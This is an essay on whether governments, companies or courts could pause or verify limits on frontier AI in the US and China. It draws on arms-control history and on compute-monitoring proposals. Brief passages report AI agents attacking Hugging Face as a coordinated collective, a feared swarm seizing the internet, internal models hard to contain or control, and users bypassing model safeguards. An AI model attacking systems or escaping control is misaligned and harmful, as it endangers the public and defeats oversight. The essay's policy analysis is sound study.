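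Whether a danger was "imminent" would probably matter more than its size. Suppose officials believed that a model had a 1 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic within the next year that would kill a million people. The expected toll would be 10,000 lives, but a judge might well decide that a 1 percent chance spread over a year was not imminent. The company would also hold most of the evidence. But a court hearing would protect developers from a government that wanted to punish them, and the defence secretary's threats against Anthropic in February 2026 show that this is a real worry.

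California, by contrast, requires companies to get the state's permission to run driverless cars. On 11 November 2026 the state barred the robotaxi company Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, which California could not have ordered, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

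The state acted on near misses, even though Waymo's overall record looks good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, the freeway ban may have caused a few injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. Regulators who can withdraw a licence can make that choice in a day and argue about it afterwards. Their job was also easier than an AI regulator's would be, since a police officer can see a car drive into a closed road.

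The federal government's quickest halt was the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Garekar reports that officials feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and that they had to use export control law because the United States has no law on AI safety. The order shows that a president can take a model off the market almost overnight. But export law governs who gets access to a technology, and the order did not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

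### China's approval system

In China, by contrast, a public chatbot stays off the market unless the regulator approves it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls the country's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. A company tests its chatbot and files the results, then waits for approval while officials run their own tests.

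Officials have used this power from the beginning. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the government approved the first group of services. That summer Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store because they lacked permits.

A regulator can also stop new releases across a whole industry by no longer issuing approvals. China approved no new video games between July 2021 and April 2022, and it could freeze new AI services in the same way without passing a law. Chinese AI companies have also switched off a feature together. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, Bloomberg reported that several leading chatbots had stopped answering questions about photographs to prevent cheating.

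Sheehan thinks China's registration and testing system did not dramatically slow innovation. This gives some support to American advocates of licensing, since the usual objection is that requiring approval would cripple the industry. But the tests barely cover abilities such as hacking, and broader tests might slow developers more. The system has been growing, and Sheehan describes strict rules for companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated content, and early safeguards for AI agents.

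China's approval system has two large gaps. First, a company may train a model and use it for its own research without approval, so regulators may never see the most dangerous one. Second, approval does not let the government withdraw a model once its weights are public, because anyone with a copy can run it. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Euronews, 2026) describes China's commitment to such open models. Beijing could order DeepSeek to close its app, but it could not recall the copies on other people's computers. Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 worldwide in June because it had kept the weights. China therefore has more power than the United States to stop a model before release, but less power to withdraw many of its best models afterwards.

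| Who might stop a model | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Can stop at any time. Some have delayed releases, but two leaders have weakened their promises to pause | Can stop at any time, unless officials want it to go on |
| A court | Can order changes if someone sues, and could block a model under Anthropic's draft bill | Unlikely to act against the Party's wishes |
| A regulator | Approval is not required. Export controls cut off two models in June 2026 | Approves public AI services before launch, and has kept unapproved ones off the market |
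| The head of government | Can act through export controls and emergency laws, but refused in September 2026 to slow development | Can order any firm to stop, but has not publicly ordered a frontier developer to stop training |

### Control and speed in Beijing

The Chinese leadership's power to halt AI matters only if it would use that power against a dangerous model. Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry, argues that Chinese officials debate how fast the country can adopt AI without weakening the Communist Party's control over information and public order. In Lee's account, Americans instead debate how fast developers should advance compared with their ability to make models safe.

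The clearest official statement is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026. His ministry is China's civilian intelligence service and also polices political threats at home. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He feared that hostile forces would use faked audio and video and automated accounts to divide Chinese society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more home-grown technology, but did not propose slowing down. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* quotes his call for "healthy and orderly development" behind a "comprehensive security barrier".

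Other parts of the government push for speed. The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The economic planning commission and the industry ministry are responsible for much of this work, and local officials want to show progress. Like the quantities in the Soviet plan, these targets are easy to check. Anyone can count how many offices have installed an AI agent, but finding out whether the agents are safe takes much longer. Unlike the Soviet plan, China's targets leave private firms to compete to supply the agents.

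Lee divides the bureaucracy roughly into a camp for control, which includes Chen's ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, and a camp for speed. Some officials and scientists worry about losing control of AI, a danger the Cyberspace Administration recognizes in its latest risk framework, but Lee thinks these officials and scientists have much less authority than either camp. The use of AI has been a formal objective of the armed forces since 2019, and she finds little in their published doctrine to suggest that they would favour restraint.

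Developers respond to these priorities. Lee reports that a Chinese company usually worries less about a future model's dangerous abilities than about breaking the rules on political content, which could put it out of business immediately. Public pressure does not counter this. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the lack of pressure to "control, not consent". Chinese citizens may be as uneasy about AI as Americans, but they have fewer ways to make officials act on their concerns.

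### September 2026

American companies have recently asked for restraint more loudly than the US or Chinese government. In July, Euronews reported that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs wanted the US government to help slow the AI race. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like "a fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

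He had thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating. Now, he wrote, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He did not ask anyone to stop training. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
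- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complied.

The companies need government help with the second step partly because competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to train models more slowly might count as a cartel, even if their reasons were good.

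Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown.

Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there might be some rules but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September, in a phone call to Huang during a conference, he called the matter "a hoax".

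Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who still co-chairs a White House advisory council, instead accused Amodei of wanting rules that would protect Anthropic from newer rivals. Sacks also thought AI companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Depending on how Congress wrote it, regulation might bankrupt the leading companies or protect them from competition, but the same rules could hardly do both.

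Sacks's better point was that no company needed permission to stop. In a post quoted by Superville and Tang, he told the companies that if they did not want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to build it. He was right that each company could stop on its own. His suggestion of an agreement was weaker, because of competition law and because, in Gan's model, a company that slows alone only partly slows its rivals. Still, Anthropic promised unilaterally only to admit evaluators, and did not promise to train its next model more slowly.

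Leaders in Congress agreed that AI needed guardrails. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "one big meeting" with the industry and warned against losing the country's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for action to slow development, but neither leader said what Congress should do.

Beijing rejected Amodei's proposed AI slowdown on 14 September. China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Chinese critics could cite the essay itself, in which Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese firms from renting computing power abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese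 commentator on technology policy, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told The News International (*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it regards AI as a matter of sovereignty. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to hold talks about AI but not to slow it. Trump wrote before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same.

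### What changed by December

Official warnings about AI grew stronger in the following weeks. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI could improve itself explosively, develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Zhipu, the developer that had signed the Seoul promise, said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what Amodei most wanted to slow. Trump softened his tone after meeting Xi again and spoke of "joint guardrails".

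In November the American government acted to slow AI development, but only in China. *從芯片斷供到算力限流，中國AI換軌提速*, an article from the Hong Kong news agency 香港新聞網, describes how on 16 November the Commerce Department extended its export controls on chips to cover the remote use of computing power. The extension resembled one of Amodei's requests. His requests for limits on American developers had led only to the White House accord, which does not limit the speed of development.

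By then some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that the companies' strongest models should go to customers at all. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could delay its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

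Staff were also debating whether to use future models only inside the companies. That would protect the public from some dangers, but Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company could keep using a withheld model to build a stronger one. Neither China's approval system nor America's voluntary reviews would necessarily catch this, because both focus on models that a company wants to release.

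The report relies on unnamed employees, and frightened staff may misjudge a model as easily as confident executives do. But these employees have seen the internal tests, and many of them would presumably lose money if their employer fell behind. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks Chinese companies are also finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

Senior Chinese advisers were not persuaded. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulators to focus on making AI systems trustworthy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remarks from the South China Morning Post. Gao does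 not decide government policy, but his view matches Chen's essay and the AI+ targets.

### Whether the leading firms wanted to freeze their lead

Sacks and the Chinese critics had different politics but a similar suspicion, that the companies in front wanted everyone to stop while they were in front. Simple arithmetic shows why a leader might. Suppose one developer is ahead of another by six months of work at today's pace, and each does one month of work per month. A year later, the lead depends on who has slowed or sped up:

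| What happens during the year | Lead, in months of today's work | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep today's pace | 6 | 6 months |
| Only the leader halves its pace | 0 | None |
| Both halve their pace | 6 | 12 months |
| AI doubles the leader's pace only | 18 | 18 months |
| AI doubles both developers' pace | 6 | 3 months |

A common speed limit doubles the time the follower needs to catch up, so it is reasonable to suspect that a leader would support one to protect its lead. A leader would like a limit even more if AI were about to speed up everyone's research, because its lead would otherwise shrink to three months. But if the leader's better models speed up mainly its own research, it would give up a large advantage by accepting a limit. Amodei wrote that self-improvement was starting across the industry, but nobody outside the companies can tell which of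 these two cases is closer to the truth.

The evidence is also mixed on whether supporters of a slowdown wanted to protect their own lead. Anthropic openly wanted to keep a lead over China. Amodei promised that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must stay ahead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. This motive explains less within the United States. Musk supported the call although he was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of the employees who wanted to stop training were asking their own companies to give up an advantage.

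Companies that propose limits can be both self-interested and correct, because who profits from a slowdown does not affect whether it would give researchers time to make AI safer. Their motive matters more for whether others will agree to the limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a 5:5:3 ratio for the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan. Many Japanese officers resented being fixed in third place, and Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China has even less reason to accept a limit that comes with a ban on the chips it needs to catch up.

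The chip controls may make Chinese restraint less likely. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese leaders loosen their control over AI when they feel behind, and tighter chip controls are likely to make them feel further behind. Defenders of the controls reply that a wide American lead would give American developers time to be cautious, as Aschenbrenner argued. For that to work, the United States has to give up some of its lead for safety, and in September the president said he wanted to keep all of it.

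Trump's refusal drew on an argument that the industry had helped to spread. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when Beijing announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and describes how technology companies promoted those fears. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he now often hears the argument that America should slow down but cannot unless China does, and that China won't.

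The events of September did not really test the claim that China won't slow down. Beijing rejected a private executive's proposal that would have left China behind. Trump never offered to slow American development if China did the same, so nobody knows how Xi would have answered. The episode is better evidence of how willing the governments are to act on their own. Several leading firms asked for a limit on their own industry, and the two governments able to impose one gave their rivalry as a reason to refuse. This runs against the expectation, held by supporters of state direction, that a government will weigh the danger more heavily than a firm does.

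## Whether outsiders can verify restraint

In September, Washington and Beijing both rejected the idea of slowing AI down. If they had agreed to it, each would have wanted proof that the other was complying. A country that gives up a dangerous technology reassures its rival only if the rival can check, and nobody could check whether countries had given up biological weapons.

### The germ weapons treaty

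On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The army had been producing anthrax and other agents at an arsenal in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and studying them at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Commanders had little use for weapons that took days to work and could drift back over their own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that biological weapons were cheap, so American research would mostly help poorer countries acquire weapons of mass destruction. In February 1970 Nixon also gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

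No foreign inspectors checked whether US agencies followed Nixon's order to destroy toxin weapons. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite the order. Congress could make the agency explain itself, but the Soviet government could not, and had to decide how far to trust Nixon.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work on vaccines and other protection. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted these terms partly because the United States had already given up the weapons and they thought it would lose little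 if another country cheated.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines. Its institutes did produce vaccines and drugs, which gave them an innocent reason to own fermenters. They also worked on plague, smallpox and antibiotic-resistant anthrax. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people. He also said a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to start.

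Alibek and many of his colleagues assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later wrote that American intelligence had fed Moscow false hints of a secret programme. Alibek changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991 and finding old buildings with nothing going on in them. By then the Soviet programme had continued for almost two decades after the treaty.

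### What happened at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged air filter, and the next shift started the machines without knowing it was missing. At least 66 people died. Officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, and the KGB took away the hospital's records.

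Rumours reached Russian émigré newspapers in the West within months. In March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, the American government asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government repeated the story about meat. In 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present evidence for that story, and several American scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible.

Insiders discredited the Soviet account. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the organisation's real work. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. At one, they noticed dents in the steel walls of a chamber that seemed to have been used for explosive tests. Their hosts blamed the dents on careless workmen. Alibek defected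 to the United States in 1992.

In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief at the time of the leak, admitted that the military had caused it. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB, and in 1993 they and American colleagues showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. A year later Meselson and others mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, directly downwind of Compound 19, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

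The deaths downwind of the Sverdlovsk weapons laboratory gave foreigners a rare clue, since such laboratories normally operate without killing anyone nearby. Even so, the West learned how large the programme was only ten years later, with the help of a defector. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia has never opened its military biological institutes to foreign inspectors.

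### Why inspection can make a country less safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why countries usually refuse when a suspicious government asks to inspect them. Inspectors who can tell whether a military base contains forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the base. A deal therefore requires inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country is tempted to attack.

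A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements conflict. Suppose a country would gain 80 by secretly acquiring a new weapon. Each attempt lowers its payoff by 2 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, so an attempt is worth 0.1 × 80 − 2 = 6. If the country arms, its rival will respond with an arms race or a war. Avoiding this response would leave the two countries better off by a combined 20, and the rival can offer the country part of that gain as a reward for staying disarmed.

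The country loses the reward R if the weapon appears, which happens with probability 0.1, or if the rival catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which happens with probability t. It therefore stays honest if

(0.1 + 0.9t) × R ≥ 6.

Better inspection raises t, so a smaller reward is enough:

| Chance of catching an attempt (t) | Smallest reward that keeps the country honest | What remains of the 20 for its rival |
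|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.6 | Nothing, so no deal is possible |
| 30% | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 13.4 |

Spies and satellites might achieve 10 percent, which is too little. Inspectors might achieve 50 percent, leaving the rival 9.1 better off than without a deal. But if their visits also reveal weaknesses that make an attack worth 12 more to the rival, the rival will do better by attacking. The country can foresee this, so it refuses inspections. If the visits reveal secrets worth only 5, both sides gain from the deal.

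Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although by then it had little to hide. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the world, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, France would not accept broad limits on weapons without inspections, and Britain refused inspections because they would expose its military weaknesses. The naval limits of the 1920s succeeded because spies could count battleships. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own.

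Coe and Vaynman estimate that these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. But the Iraqi example depends on what Saddam believed, which is hard to separate from his wish to make his neighbours think he still had the weapons.

The same logic applies more strongly to closed states. An inspector learns less from visiting an American air base, because much about the base is already public through budgets, congressional hearings and local newspapers. A visit to a Soviet base might have revealed its location, purpose and the poor state of its equipment all at once. A one-party government may also fear what its citizens will tell foreigners, or what foreigners will tell its citizens. A closed state therefore needs inspection more than an open one does to convince others, but also has more to lose by accepting it. An open country may still refuse inspection,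 as Britain did in the 1920s.

### The American refusal of 2001

The United States has also refused outside verification, and not only for military reasons. From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators in Geneva that his government would not accept the draft or try to improve it.

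He argued that it would not catch cheats, since a factory can make a vaccine one week and a weapon the next, and that it would put American commercial and defence secrets at risk. The drug industry had lobbied against routine visits. Its concern had some basis, because a company may spend years developing a strain of microbe, and anyone with a sample could grow more of it.

In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built copies of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had secretly assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said both projects were defensive and legal, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed.

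The refusal did not make the American programme as dangerous as Biopreparat, because Congress, the press and former employees would have found a programme of that size in Maryland very hard to miss. But it gave other governments an excuse to keep their laboratories closed to inspectors, and the convention still has no inspectors of its own. A treaty that depends on private firms can therefore fail because a lobby objects, whereas the Soviet government never needed Biopreparat's consent.

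### Inspectors at the factory gate

Inspection has worked when negotiators found something inspectors could check without learning much else. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years while each other's inspectors watched.

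It was difficult to make sure that neither side built more of the missiles banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory for 13 years and check every vehicle leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile. In return, Soviet inspectors lived near Salt Lake City, Utah, and watched the gates of a plant at Magna where Hercules, a private company, had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II, which was also banned.

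The inspectors could measure railway wagons and open a few missile canisters a year, but they stayed outside the workshops and never saw how either side built its missiles. In 1990, officials at the Soviet factory objected to a new X-ray scanner and sent missiles out without letting the Americans scan them, and the two governments had to settle the dispute. The arrangement nevertheless survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and lasted until 2001.

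American negotiators had earlier demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site in the Soviet Union at short notice. When Gorbachev's government showed that it might agree, the Americans backed away from the demand because their intelligence agencies and defence contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their own facilities.

Inspectors watching one gate also could not detect missiles built elsewhere. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty by testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from it. Votkinsk had not built that missile, so inspectors there would have missed it even if they had still been at the gate.

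### Chemical plants and a Siberian radar

Private firms have accepted foreign inspectors on a much larger scale under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Companies that make or use certain chemicals must declare them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has carried out several thousand inspections of industrial sites. A firm can cover sensitive equipment, switch off screens and withhold papers unrelated to the treaty, as long as it gives inspectors another way to check that it is complying.

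The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had helped to write the inspection rules, and it stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out, because members restrict sales of some chemicals to non-members. The Senate still attached conditions when it approved the treaty in 1997, including one that forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, including that of the United States, which finished destroying its own in 2023. They have been much worse at finding weapons that members did not declare. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons, and six months later a Soviet-designed nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Any member can demand a surprise inspection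 of a suspicious site in another member country, but none ever has.

In 1983 the United States discovered a huge Soviet radar under construction at Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, from satellite photographs, without needing inspectors. The radar was hundreds of kilometres from any border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. A 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed the two countries to build large early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward, so that neither could use them to guide a defence of the interior. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

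In 1987 Soviet officials let three American congressmen, with experts and a journalist, walk around the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar plainly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the government tore it down. The planners had apparently put it there to avoid the cost of building on frozen ground farther north. Satellites had revealed the radar in 1983, but the Soviet government admitted the violation only after six more years, a change of leader and an American refusal to conclude another arms treaty until the radar was gone.

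The Soviet Union hid a programme of some 60,000 people for years but could not hide one building. A rival that wants to check a promise about AI needs to know whether an AI project could be hidden like the programme or would be detected like the building.

### Counting chips instead of reading minds

A trained AI model is a file that anyone can copy onto a small drive, but training one from scratch takes equipment that is far harder to hide. California's safety law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a company would need about 32,000 chips to reach the threshold in 90 days. They would draw some 45 megawatts, about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes use. With 1,000 chips, the same training would take about eight years. Newer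 chips are several times faster, but a company would still need thousands of them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a treaty would ideally ban dangerous AI, but that nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule. It instead proposes a ban on using chips for large training runs, which inspectors could check. They would first rule out computers too small to matter, such as personal machines, and then confirm that the remaining data centres were not being used for such runs.

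It is hard for outsiders to confirm that a developer is not training a new model, because the same chips also run existing ones. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would put permanent inspectors in declared data centres and let an international body limit how fast chips can send data to one another. Such a limit would hinder training more than ordinary use, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to all of its parameters, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly work in small groups and send out short pieces of text.

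For example, a model with a trillion parameters might need to exchange two terabytes at each training step. Over a link of one gigabit a second, that takes almost four and a half hours, so 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. The same link could easily carry 100,000 words of text a second. But researchers have found ways to train on separate groups of chips that exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. With one exchange every 500 steps, the link would add only about five weeks. An inspector would therefore have to limit the size of each group as well as how fast the groups could exchange data. Much recent training also consists of a model answering questions and learning from its scores, which looks much like ordinary use.

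*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six methods, so that a cheater who gets past one may be caught by another. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. Some of the devices do not exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a government determined to cheat.

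Outsiders could also monitor data centres from a distance. According to the draft treaty, a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic give clues about what it is doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce an AI agreement, draws on American intelligence methods for measuring such physical traces and on manufacturers' designs for prefabricated data centres, which matter because a party breaking the agreement could build one quickly.

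The proposals ask different things of governments and firms:

| Method | What a government must accept | What a firm must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Open its chip factories' and customs records | Declare every large group of chips |
| Watching from outside | Satellites overhead, and perhaps sensors near its data centres | Very little |
| Inspectors inside data centres | Foreigners in the country's most valuable buildings, including military ones | Strangers close to its models and its customers' data |
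| Devices on chips and cables | Equipment that a rival may have helped to design | Slower or more expensive computing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Citizens who report to foreigners without punishment | Staff whom secrecy agreements do not bind |

China's government could order every company to declare its chips within a week. An American administration would probably need a law, and companies could challenge it in court, though the draft treaty notes that governments have often monitored private businesses continuously. The United States has the advantage when inspectors rely on insiders. An American engineer who talked to inspectors could lose her job, as the dismissals at OpenAI suggest, while a Chinese engineer might be charged with spying. Even so, the Soviet biological programme came to light mainly through insiders who took that kind of risk.

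Chips could help with verification. Engineers have proposed a chip that stops after a set number of operations unless its owner obtains a new licence. The buyer would have to trust whoever issues the licences. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track them or shut them down, which Nvidia denied. China is also relying less on American chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" for a more advanced Nvidia chip as Chinese firms build their own. A treaty that tracked only Nvidia's sales would miss the Chinese chips, so inspectors would also have to visit Chinese chip factories.

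Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies fairly strongly to AI. An inspector in a data centre might learn how to steal a model, and a stolen copy is the whole product, as a sample of a microbe is. A data centre may also serve both an intelligence agency and a shopping website. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that, for technology in general, arms control is hardest when outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is used throughout both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors at Votkinsk could count missiles because an SS-20 has no civilian use. AI meets both conditions, so the proposals are to check the amount of computing without seeing its content.

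For now, large training runs are therefore closer to the radar than to the germ weapons program in how easily outsiders can check them. Better training methods could make them harder to check, because each improvement lets a smaller and less visible group of chips produce the same model. Checking a company's promise not to use an existing model for internal AI research would be nearly as hard as checking what Biopreparat was doing.

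### The dialogue and the incident channel

Washington and Beijing have agreed to much more modest measures, a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The governments announced both on 26 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, with the next round of dialogue due in November. Two days earlier, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

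The US and Chinese announcements of the dialogue used different terms for the technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that, according to the White House fact sheet, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still called it artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

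Neither government said what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security. On 2 October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with Chinese state television, said that negotiators had run out of time and left the details for November. It listed questions for them: what makes a risk "major", which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a country that fails to report.

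Bessent raised expectations on 10 November when he said that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026) and that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

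Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

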